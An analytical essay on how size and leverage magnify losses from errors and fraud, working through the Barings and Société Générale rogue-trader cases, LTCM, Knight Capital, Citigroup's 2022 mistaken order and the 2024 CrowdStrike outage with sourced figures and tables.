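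In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about $7 billion, mostly in selling off positions that a trader had hidden. Taleb and Charles Tapiero use the case in a working paper, quoted by Felix Salmon (2009) in *The risks of consolidation*, to compare ten small banks with one bank ten times the size of each. Every small bank has a yearly chance p of finding a hidden position of $6.5 billion, which they assume costs almost nothing to sell. The large bank has the same chance p of finding a hidden position of $65 billion, which costs $6.5 billion to sell. The expected yearly loss is therefore close to zero for the ten small banks combined and p × $6.5 billion for the large one.

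Under the square-root law, the cost of a smaller sale would not be negligible. A sale a tenth of the size would cost about 1/32 as much, or roughly $200 million. Ten such sales would cost about $2 billion, so splitting up the large bank would save around two-thirds of the expected loss. This assumes the ten traders are caught at different times.

The comparison also assumes that the hidden position grows with the bank. A large bank could instead have ten trading desks with separate limits, so that a trader on any one desk could hide no more than a trader at a small bank. Taleb's own chapter offers some support for this. He cites Bent Flyvbjerg's research on large building projects, where cost overruns grew with size for bridges and tunnels but not for roads, which builders can lay in short segments. If so, the damage depends more on the size of the largest part that one error can spoil than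 on the size of the whole organisation.

*Risk externalities and too big to fail* (Taleb and Tapiero, 2010), the published version of the banking argument, examines the harm to outsiders. A bank can lose no more than its own capital, but the losses it causes to others have no such limit. Taleb and Tapiero derive a condition under which each extra dollar the bank puts at risk adds more expected harm to outsiders than the dollar before. They assume that the bank's own risks follow an extreme distribution and that outside losses follow an unbounded Pareto distribution, in which gigantic losses are rare but never rare enough to ignore. The result need not hold if outside losses have a ceiling.

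Data on actual banks lend the conclusion some support. In *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, Curti, Frame and Mihov (2022) studied losses from causes such as failed processes and misconduct at large US banking companies. The very largest had extreme losses more often and lost more per dollar of assets than the others, which means losses rose faster than size. But the difference came largely from faulty products and failures in the banks' duties to clients, so it is weak evidence about the cost of selling off a rogue trader's positions.

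### Where the damage levels off, and what size is good for

Damage can't stay convex forever, because hitting a broken cup harder does no more harm. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, state formally that one shock of size n × z does more harm than n shocks of size z, as long as n × z stays below the breaking point. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, describe the S-shaped curve that results when a response has both a floor and a ceiling. The harm from a dose, for example, might rise slowly, then steeply, and then flatten out. Along the flat part, doubling the dose adds almost no harm, and extreme outcomes are less common than extreme doses.

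Some limits on losses only shift the damage to someone else. A homeowner with insurance loses no more than the deductible, however bad the fire, and the insurer pays the rest. Once a fund has lost all its capital, further losses fall on its lenders. So if the owner's losses level off, that is only weak evidence that the total damage has levelled off too.

Taleb and Douady also suggest a simple check for convexity, which is to ask a bank that reports its expected loss in a 15% market fall to repeat the calculation for 10% and 20%. If the loss increases more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, it is growing faster than the fall, which can't be seen from the 15% figure alone.

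Gains also grow with leverage, but the expected-loss formula leaves them out. Baxter (2012), in *Betting Big*, describes large banks' argument that they offer services and infrastructure small banks can't match, but he finds no conclusive case for or against large banks. Curti and colleagues note that the four largest US banking companies' share of the industry's assets rose from 23% in 2000 to 42% in 2016, partly because technology had made large banks more efficient. That efficiency did not raise their valuations, which suggests that size has drawbacks too. In the *Large Banks and Systemic Risk* (2023) model, a large bank keeps systemic risk close to zero while it stays solvent, but causes many small banks to fail if it defaults. On balance, the large bank raised systemic risk unless it was small relative to the market.

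More leverage helps at first and hurts later if gains grow in proportion to size and losses grow faster. Suppose that leverage L brings an expected gain of 10 × L and an expected loss of L to the power 1.5, the rate at which selling costs grow. The net benefit is 68 at leverage 10 and peaks at about 148 near leverage 44. It falls to zero at leverage 100 and to −828 at 200. The turning point depends entirely on the assumed numbers, and the exponent has been measured well only for selling costs, not for authority over people or for software.

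## How did single traders at Barings and Société Générale lose so much?

Nick Leeson lost £927 million of Barings' money in Singapore between 1992 and 1995. Jérôme Kerviel lost €4.9 billion of Société Générale's money in Paris, most of it in three weeks of January 2008. Both men had jobs that should have carried almost no market risk, but they secretly bet on share indexes and kept false records to hide it. Investigators later examined the trades in detail, so we can estimate how much of the damage came from bad judgment, from lying, and from the size of the bank behind the trader.

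### An account for small errors

Barings was Britain's oldest merchant bank. Leeson joined its securities arm as a clerk in 1989 and moved to Singapore in April 1992, where he traded on the local futures exchange, SIMEX, for a subsidiary, Baring Futures Singapore. According to National Library Board Singapore's *Collapse of Barings*, he opened error account 88888 on 3 July. Firms use error accounts to hold mistaken trades until they can resolve them.

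In his memoir, *Rogue Trader*, Leeson traces the disaster to a mistake on 17 July, when an inexperienced colleague sold 20 futures contracts for a client who had asked her to buy 20. Correcting it would have cost about £20,000, but Leeson hid the error in account 88888 instead of reporting it. According to *Case Study*, from the risk-management software company Pirani, the employee instead bought 20 Japanese government bond contracts by mistake, and Leeson opened the account that same day to cover it up.

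The dates don't fit that version. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the British inquiry, reports that Leeson had a consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London on or around 8 July, more than a week before the 20-contract error. That error therefore can't have been his reason, though he may have had an innocent one, such as sparing head office small items. Twenty contracts also can't explain the early losses, which had reached S$8.8 million, or about £3 million, by the end of September.

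The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), did not settle this. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the investigators could not determine Leeson's motives. He blamed legal obstacles in Singapore and added that Leeson had declined to co-operate (Hansard, 1995). The story of the colleague's slip therefore rests largely on Leeson's own word.

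### How Leeson turned losses into profits

Leeson's official business was "switching". The same futures contract on the Nikkei 225, the main index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. He would buy where it was cheaper, sell the same amount where it was more expensive, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. Because the two sides matched, a rise or fall in the Nikkei should not have affected his profit.

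Leeson could fake his results because he ran both the trading and the back office, which records and settles trades. One method used cross trades, in which a single firm is both buyer and seller. On 23 January 1995, for example, the hidden account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts from an official switching account at 17,810 points, but Leeson's staff recorded the price as 18,815. Each contract was worth ¥500 per index point, so the false price moved 3,000 × 500 × 1,005 yen, or about ¥1.5 billion (nearly £10 million), from the hidden account to the official one, where it appeared as profit.

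His managers therefore saw a profit of £28.5 million for 1994, a year in which he lost £185 million. They proposed a bonus of $720,000 for him.

### The options and the Kobe earthquake

Leeson also sold options on the Nikkei, which Barings had never allowed him to do. He mostly sold straddles, a call and a put with the same strike price and expiry date. Suppose both have a strike of 19,000 points and together bring in a premium of 1,000 points. If the Nikkei is at 19,000 when they expire, both options are worthless and the seller keeps the 1,000 points. The seller breaks even at 18,000 or 20,000 and loses 2,000 points at 16,000. Leeson writes that he sold options partly to raise cash to cover the shortfall in account 88888. He sold 34,400 of them in November and December 1994 alone, and most of his strikes were between 18,500 and 20,000.

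On 17 January 1995 an earthquake devastated the Japanese city of Kobe. The Nikkei stood at 19,350 that day and ended the week at 18,950. That Friday, Leeson bought 10,814 Nikkei futures. He may have thought the market had overreacted, or hoped to push the index back up and rescue his options. He was not hedging, because protecting the puts he had sold would have meant selling futures.

On Monday the Nikkei fell to about 17,785. Friday's purchase had lost about ¥6.3 billion, or £40 million, in one trading day. Leeson kept buying, and account 88888 held 27,158 contracts by 27 January and 60,846 by 22 February.

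If Leeson had kept Friday's 10,814 contracts and bought no more, by a rough estimate he would have been down a little under £50 million on them on 23 February, when the index touched 17,580. Instead, he lost £619 million in the first eight weeks of 1995. Some of that came from the options and some from a separate bet that Japanese government bonds would fall, when they rose. Even allowing for those, he lost far more by buying more Nikkei futures after the first loss than he did on the first purchase.

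Leeson also had a chance to stop. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), at one point in early February he had won back everything he had lost since New Year. But the hidden account still held more than £200 million in losses from earlier years, and he kept trading. This looks like loss chasing by a trader who counted his losses from the day they began, not from New Year. In the last two weeks of February all his markets moved against him, and a quarter of the final loss came on a single day.

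### How fast the loss grew

The table uses the British inquiry's figures where they exist and compares each one with Barings' recorded capital of £350 million at the end of 1994.

| Date | Hidden loss so far | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 1992 | about £3 million | 1% |
| End of 1993 | £23 million | 7% |
| End of 1994 | £208 million | 59% |
| End of January 1995 | about £240 million | 69% |
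| 27 February 1995 | £827 million | 236% |
| After closing all positions | £927 million | 265% |

Accounts of the collapse give different totals, mostly because they count losses up to different dates. The £827 million covers losses up to 27 February, and closing the remaining positions cost another £100 million. The S$2.2 billion in the Singapore inspectors' report was about £950 million at the exchange rate of the time, which roughly matches the combined £927 million.

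The figures for the end of 1994 are harder to reconcile. The Singapore inspectors put the loss at S$373.9 million, or only about £165 million. Each inquiry had trouble getting documents from the other country, which may explain the gap.

The January figure also comes from the Singapore inspectors, whom The Independent quotes as saying that losses by the end of that month were only a quarter of the eventual total and that Barings could probably have averted collapse until February. A loss of £208 million at the end of 1994 was serious but survivable. By the inquiry's numbers, it would have left about £140 million of capital and turned the bank's draft 1994 profit of £102 million into a loss of £83 million. Those numbers don't support another article in The Independent, which mentions evidence that the bank was technically bankrupt by then.

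### London pays the margin calls

SIMEX required a deposit of ¥625,000 per Nikkei contract, according to The Independent's *Road to ruin paved by £220m trading on own account*. With the index at 18,000, each contract was worth ¥9 million, so the financial leverage was about 14 to 1. But Leeson's roughly 61,000 contracts would still have needed about £245 million in deposits, before any losses, which no private trader in his position could have raised.

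Clarke told Parliament that Barings' London office sent Leeson the cash without independently checking the requests. Managers seem to have believed they were lending it to clients. They did not ask why they had lent these clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral, and the bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that funding to the Singapore office had reached twice the capital of the entire group just before the collapse.

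Barings had plenty of warnings. In August 1994 its internal auditors called Leeson's dual role "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four back-office duties, including signing cheques, but he kept them all. The Independent also quotes the auditors' concern that his departure to a competitor would speed the erosion of the office's profits. On 11 January 1995, six days before the earthquake, a SIMEX official wrote to complain that nobody could explain a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888, citing the account by number.

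The size of the fake profits was a warning sign. Matched trades on two exchanges should earn small, steady sums, and competitors with more capital and bigger teams could make the same trades. Yet Barings' managers at one point credited Leeson with more than 60% of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising".

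On 23 February a settlements clerk on loan from London asked Leeson about a discrepancy. Leeson left the office, saying he had to visit his wife in hospital, and the couple flew to Kuala Lumpur that night. Colleagues found the losses the next day. Barings went into administration on 26 February, and the Dutch group ING bought it in March. Leeson later pleaded guilty in Singapore to deceiving the auditors and cheating the exchange, and was sentenced to six and a half years.

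In a 2003 case, a British court held the auditors of Barings' Singapore office negligent over the 1992 and 1993 accounts but reduced the damages because of the bank's own negligence. The judge found "a high level of fault" among Barings' managers, according to BCR's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*.

### Kerviel and the hidden profit

Kerviel worked on a small desk in Paris that sold turbo warrants, a kind of option that expires early if the underlying share or index crosses a set level. The desk hedged what it sold and had an overall market risk limit of €125 million.

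According to *Mission Green* (2008), the final report by Société Générale's inspectors, Kerviel made his first sizeable unauthorised bet in July 2005, about €10 million on shares in the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed an uncovered position and told him off, but missed the fake trades Kerviel had entered to hide it. By August 2006 his hidden positions had reached about €140 million. Unlike Leeson, Kerviel made money at first. The interim findings, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), estimate that these early bets made €180,000 in 2005 and €1.8 million in 2006.

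Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody replaced him for more than two months. In March Kerviel himself approved the monthly results of his main portfolio. By then he was selling futures to bet on a fall in the DAX, the main German share index. His position grew from about €850 million on 24 January to €5.6 billion at the end of March and more than €30 billion in July.

German shares rose for much of that time. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, puts his hidden loss at more than €2.5 billion at its peak. Then the American mortgage crisis caused markets to fall. He closed the position in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and closed that one too. By 31 December he had made €1.5 billion for the year and held no index position.

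This left him with a profit he could not report, because nobody could make €1.5 billion within a €125 million limit. The inspectors found three kinds of false entry, and he needed all of them to hide his gains as well as his risks:

- 947 fake trades that appeared to cancel out his real positions. He often gave them start dates weeks away, since nobody would ask the other party for confirmation until a few days before, and then he cancelled them and entered new ones.
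- 115 fake trades in matched pairs, which invented a loss or a gain. On 1 March 2007 he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. He had no position at the end of it but showed a loss of €22.7 million.
- At least nine false accounting adjustments. Staff checked these only at month end, so he removed them before then.

Kerviel declared some of his gains, reporting €43 million of earnings for 2007, more than half his desk's total. Of this, €25 million supposedly came from trading warrants issued by competitors, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to that business. He asked for a bonus of €600,000, and the bank settled on €300,000. The inspectors found no sign that he had taken money directly.

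Kerviel was caught because of how he hid his €1.5 billion profit. At the close of 2007 he recorded eight fake forward contracts (private agreements similar to futures) to offset it. On 2 January he began changing the other party to these contracts from a Société Générale subsidiary to a small outside broker. Contracts that large with a small broker looked very risky, and they stood out in a routine calculation of how much capital the bank had to hold. For several days Kerviel told colleagues that he had cancelled the contracts, then that they were really with a different bank, and he forged emails to support this. On Saturday 19 January a manager arranged to call that bank, and the lie was exposed.

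By then he had also bought €49 billion of index futures in 13 working days, this time betting on a rise. He bought an average of nearly €4 billion a day, about 30 times the whole desk's limit.

### Were there 75 alerts or 93?

The best count of the warnings about Kerviel is 74, from the final report by the bank's inspectors in May 2008. Many accounts say the bank ignored 75, which is the total in the inspectors' interim report from February. The final report dropped two of those alerts and added one. Other accounts say 93, which the Risk.net article attributes to the bank's report without giving a breakdown. Neither of the bank's tables adds up to that figure.

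The final table links 39 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly. The inspectors could not link the other ten to it. Staff usually followed up on alerts as their procedures required, rather than ignoring them. They asked Kerviel or his assistant about the anomaly, got an answer, and watched him correct or cancel the trade. One employee admitted that she had not understood his explanation. But they rarely checked the answer with anyone else or told a superior, even when the sums ran to hundreds of millions.

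If each of the 39 direct alerts had offered an independent 10% chance of exposing the fraud, the chance of missing it 38 times in a row would have been about 2%. Either each check was far weaker than that or the checks shared a weakness. The inspectors' account suggests a shared weakness, because most of the checks depended on Kerviel's explanation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. Another department with a list of questions would therefore have added very little protection.

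Kerviel's assistant may have made things worse. He entered almost 15% of the fake trades, and on 31 December he emailed Kerviel a figure very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors suspected collusion but left the matter to the courts, and only Kerviel stood trial.

Other warnings never reached anyone who could interpret them. Five times in the first 18 days of January, the back office added more than €500 million in cash to the deposits on futures. It had done so only once in all of 2007. Its job was to check that the amount billed matched the bank's records, and it did. The previous November, the derivatives exchange Eurex had written to ask why 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, had been bought in two hours. The bank passed Kerviel's explanation on to the exchange.

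### The sale and the courts

Société Générale sold the position between Monday 21 and Wednesday 23 January, while share prices around the world were falling sharply. It lost €6.4 billion on the sale, but the hidden profit from 2007 reduced its total loss to €4.9 billion.

Kerviel's lawyers blamed the bank for selling so much so quickly. Large sales do push prices down, but the inspectors did not separate that effect from the general fall. If the bank had held on, it would have kept a €49 billion bet it had not chosen to make, and it might have lost more.

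In 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data in the bank's computers. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2012. The judges rejected his claim that his superiors had known what he was doing. The inspectors had also concluded that his superiors tolerated smaller bets within the day but did not know of the huge positions.

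France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but threw out the damages, because the lower court had not taken the bank's own failings into account. In 2016 an appeal court in Versailles found that those failings had played a major part in the loss and cut the damages to €1 million, about 0.02% of the original sum. The courts did not think that a deliberate fraud excused the people who failed to notice it, though the size of the cut does not mean that the bank caused 99.98% of the loss. The French banking regulator had already fined the bank €4 million in 2008 for weak controls.

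### Why Barings failed and Société Générale survived

Kerviel lost several times as much as Leeson, but Société Générale was a far larger bank, with about €27 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2007.

| | Barings | Société Générale |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden position near the end | about £21 billion | €49 billion |
| Bank's capital | about £350 million | about €27 billion |
| Position divided by capital | about 60 | 1.8 |
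| Final loss | £927 million | €4.9 billion |
| Loss divided by capital | 2.6 | 0.18 |

The ratio of 60 overstates the danger Barings faced. About £12 billion of the position was in Japanese government bonds, whose prices move much less than share prices, and another £4 billion was in options whose puts and calls could not all lose at once. *Not Just One Man* also gives a slightly higher figure for capital, which would lower the ratio to 55. Even so, the Nikkei futures alone came to about 12 times the bank's capital, so an 8% fall in the index would have wiped that capital out. Kerviel's position would have had to lose more than half its value to wipe out Société Générale's capital.

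Timing also mattered. Société Générale announced its loss on 24 January, after it had sold off the positions, so investors knew how large the loss was. The bank soon raised €5.5 billion of new capital. Barings had to look for a rescuer over a weekend while Leeson's positions were still open. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, nobody would step in because nobody knew how large the losses would be. The Independent's *Barings dealer's £1m boast* reports that Clarke said he would not have agreed to use public money for the "unlimited liabilities" of the outstanding contracts.

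Leeson also held about half of all open March contracts on the Nikkei and 85% of those on Japanese government bonds. His share of the market was so large that anyone taking over his position would have had trouble selling it without moving the price.

### Was this ordinary error or fraud?

Critics treat such cases as fraud, not ordinary error, because both traders lied for years and went to prison for it. Whether the critics are right depends on which part of each case we consider, because the first mistake, the raised stakes, the concealment and the poor supervision contributed to the losses in different ways.

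Leverage had almost no effect on the first mistake at Barings. If Leeson's account of the 20 contracts is right, the mistake cost about £20,000, which the bank could easily have paid. Kerviel began instead with bets that broke the rules but made money, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

The bank's money multiplied the damage most directly when the traders raised their stakes. Leeson's purchases after the earthquake turned a loss of tens of millions into one of hundreds of millions. Kerviel also greatly increased his bet against the DAX during the months when it was losing. But it is hard to say how far loss chasing explains either man's behavior. Once Leeson had hidden £200 million, discovery meant ruin however much more he lost, and a lucky week might have saved him. Even someone without that bias might have taken the same gamble with other people's money. Kerviel began January 2008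 with a hidden profit of €1.5 billion, so he was not trying to get even when he started building the position that cost Société Générale €6.4 billion. Overconfidence after a huge win seems more likely.

The critics' case is strongest on concealment. Kerviel's position lost about 13% of its value. If he had made the same bet openly, using his desk's entire €125 million limit, he would have lost about €16 million. He had to deceive the bank to build a position that lost roughly 400 times as much. His deception included forging emails, which isn't an ordinary error even on a generous definition. Few people go that far. Société Générale's inspectors looked closely at 315 other people in its trading businesses, chosen because their trades or records resembled Kerviel's in some way, and found nobody else using his methods.

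The lies made detection less likely, but the losses grew so large because the lies also gave each man access to leverage that his employer had never meant him to have. Kerviel could buy €49 billion of futures because exchanges and brokers trusted Société Générale to pay. If he had traded on his own credit, the same dishonesty would have ruined only his household.

The supervisors made the ordinary errors that leverage most clearly multiplied. With the possible exception of Kerviel's assistant, they seem to have been competent people who meant well. They trusted a colleague with a good record, left a post empty for ten weeks, paid a bill because it matched the records, and assumed that another department was checking. These lapses are all common in offices where nothing terrible happens, though the Reserve Bank of Australia found it "puzzling" that experienced bankers failed so badly at Barings.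 Kerviel's new manager did not regularly open the two programs that listed his traders' deals and explained their profits, an omission that could have cost at most €1 million on a desk whose losses were capped at that amount. The inspectors believed that using the programs would have exposed the fraud, and he had nine months to do so before the final bet.

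## Do authorised bets and plain slips end the same way?

Deceit doesn't explain all of these disasters. Critics can argue that it caused Nick Leeson's and Jérôme Kerviel's losses, because both men hid what they were doing. But the partners of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors), chose its bets openly. At Knight Capital, Citigroup and the security company CrowdStrike, software carried out somebody's error before anyone could stop it. Regulators found that Knight and Citigroup had broken rules on trading controls, but nobody at either firm was running a secret position.

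### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

LTCM opened in 1994 with a strategy devised by Nobel prize-winning economists and famous Wall Street traders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). One of its main trades was a bet that two similar prices would converge. Suppose one government bond costs slightly less than another because it is harder to sell. The fund buys the cheaper bond, borrows the more expensive one and sells it, and profits if the gap closes. General changes in interest rates hardly matter because they move both prices together. The profit is small, perhaps 0.2% of the position, so the fund borrows heavily. With leverage of 25, that profit becomes 5% of its capital.

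This worked very well for several years. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, reports returns after fees of about 40% in 1995 and 1996 and just under 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 the partners returned $2.7 billion to investors, which cut the fund's capital from about $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion, but they apparently kept its positions the same size. Based on the $125 billion of assets it held the following August, the payout raised the fund's leverage from about 17 times its capital to 26 times.

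On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August alone, which left it with $2.3 billion of capital and leverage of about 54.

The fund regularly revalued its positions at market prices, so nobody had to uncover these losses. The partners knew they were in trouble but could not get out of their positions. In a few futures markets the fund held well over 10% of all open contracts, and selling would have moved prices further against it. On 23 September, fourteen banks and brokers agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. They acted out of self-interest. LTCM had estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest trading partners between $3 billion and $5 billion.

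From January to the end of August, LTCM lost $2.5 billion, or about 2% of its assets. Most hedge funds at the time had leverage below 2, so the same percentage fall would have cost them less than 4% of their capital. This comparison is rough, because LTCM also held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1.4 trillion. The $2.7 billion it paid out in 1997 may have mattered as much as any trade, since that was three-quarters of what the rescuers later had to put in.

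The partners mistakenly thought they had made many different bets. They traded bonds, shares and derivatives in North America, Europe and Asia, but most of the money was bet on a fall in the extra return on risky or hard-to-sell assets. Suppose a fund holds 100 equal trades. If they are unrelated, many gains and losses cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is 10 times that of a single trade. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, it is about 55 times. LTCM's models used data from calmer years, when such trades had moved more independently. The firm maintained that the fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500. This was overprecision, and the partners used the same models to decide how much they could safely borrow.

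The partners lost far more than was likely according to their models, and in many markets at once. That is hard to put down to bad luck, although good bets sometimes lose and a single loss can't prove that the partners misjudged the odds. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets points out that management fees gave them a reason to raise leverage. But they had their own money in the fund and lost most of it, so I doubt that fees explain the whole decision.

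LTCM's lenders could have restrained it, but they accepted very little information about its risks, partly because of the partners' reputations and record. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report to Congress, likewise blames weak credit checks by banks and brokers for letting the fund grow so large. At Barings, too, a trader who needed more scrutiny got less because he appeared to be successful.

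### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure back nine years:

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
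2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone switched it on, it would now keep sending orders.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
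4. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Part of the loss came from Knight's own effect on prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

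The staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, because incoming orders then switched on Power Peg there as well. This was a mistake in Reason's sense, made under severe time pressure, although going back to the previous version is a sensible response to most software faults.

Knight had several chances to avoid the loss. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody treated such messages as alerts. The account that collected unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight had also installed the code on a few servers at a time, a common way to catch faults early. That probably could not have helped, because the exchange's programme had not yet started and no live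 order was using the flag.

Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Other firms bailed Knight out, and it merged with one of them, Getco, the next year. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented this.

### Citigroup, 2022

The Citigroup trader who typed 58 million into the wrong field did check the order. One box on the screen normally showed the order's value, calculated from the price of a share index. That morning the price feed had failed, and the system used −1 instead of the real price of $7,684.40. The box therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other boxes showed the correct value of $444 billion, but the trader looked only at the wrong one.

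A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the "soft" warnings with one click. One warning was about the total size of the order, but because of the same failed price feed it showed only that the total could not be found. Two safeguards had therefore failed for the same reason, as the checks on Kerviel had. A final box showed the remaining total, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

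This carelessness is easier to understand because people who see many false alarms learn to dismiss them. According to the PRA, a trader on the same desk had already clicked through a pop-up in November 2020, and explained that traders often got them because of problems with data and price limits.

The FCA sets out what happened to the order at each stage:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
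| Trader's mistaken order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits the trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

Even after all these controls, $24.6 billion could still be traded, more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup was lucky that the selling program spread its orders over the whole day, so it sold only 24 times the intended amount in 14 minutes.

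The main weakness was that the limits applied to each stock separately. Any order for less than $2 billion of one stock could pass, and the error was spread over hundreds of stocks. Citigroup later cut the limit per stock to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on the whole basket. Even the new basket limit would allow an order almost 70 times the size the trader intended. Another control suspended a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had loosened it from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

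The people watching for errors did no better. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave for a bank holiday. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about large orders and did not pass them on. While European shares fell, its staff phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why. A second monitoring team used a system that filtered out most of the alerts, and it emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had found the error by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked something correctly.

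By then an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total, more than the error had cost.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that detects attacks on computers. The software starts early in the boot process and runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a software fault can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends out new detection rules as data files, so it can respond to new kinds of attack without changing the program.

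According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the trouble began in February 2024 with a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules all had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed to read the missing value.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed the 21st input. An automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also written for 21 inputs. When the program tried to read the 21st, it went past the end of its list into memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

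The update hit an estimated 8.5 million computers in those 78 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. Otherwise unrelated organisations failed at the same time because they had bought the same product.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that machines offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. For the others, withdrawing the file was not enough, because a computer that crashes on startup may be unable to download the correction. About 99% of the usual number of machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later. CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages at the time. If it had first sent this one to 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged releases, although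 these make most customers wait longer for the newest protection.

The company had legal reasons to word its analysis carefully. Still, the analysis is specific and unflattering, and it fits the crash data that Microsoft examined separately.

Much of the cost fell on customers and their insurers. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that two years after the outage, United was suing one of its insurers over a $5 million share of its losses.

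### How the endings differ

| | Initial error | Means commanded | Time to detection | What limited the loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM | Took one large bet for many separate ones | $125 billion of assets on $4.8 billion of capital | Losses visible at once; rescue 37 days after Russia's default | Creditors' fear of a default | Original owners left with 10% of the fund |
| Knight | Missed one server of eight | An automatic router with direct access to exchanges | Staff saw positions growing at the opening; 45 minutes to stop | Staff finally stopped the orders | Over $460 million lost; bailout and merger |
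| Citigroup | Typed a value into the wrong field | An order for $444 billion | 11 minutes; 14 to cancel | Automatic limits, slow selling and a chance check | $48 million lost, plus fines |
| CrowdStrike | Defined 21 inputs and supplied 20 | Software on millions of computers | At most 78 minutes | Withdrawal of the file; some machines offline | 8.5 million computers hit; about ten days to recover |

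Slips and bad bets tend to end differently, though both can do enormous damage without any deceit. Nobody at Citigroup wanted to sell $444 billion of shares, so once the trader saw what was happening, there was no reason to debate whether to stop. The cost depended mostly on how many minutes had passed. A bad bet can look just like a good one for years, and even when it starts losing, the people who made it may reasonably think that prices will recover. Better monitoring would have saved Knight a great deal of money but done little for LTCM, which needed smaller positions or more capital before the trouble started.

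In the table, losses do not simply rise with leverage. Citigroup's trader entered by far the largest order but caused the smallest trading loss. Knight's unwanted positions came to less than $7 billion, yet it lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup. We therefore can't judge much about the damage from how much someone could command unless we also know how much got past the controls and how long the error continued.

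### What famous cases leave out

We know about these four cases because they went badly. Anyone who works backwards from a disaster will usually find an ordinary error and a failed check, because large organisations have plenty of both. Suppose technicians across the industry miss a server 1,000 times a year and one miss ends in disaster. If they missed a server only ten times a year and one miss still ended in disaster, the risk from each miss would be a hundred times higher, but the inquiry report would read the same.

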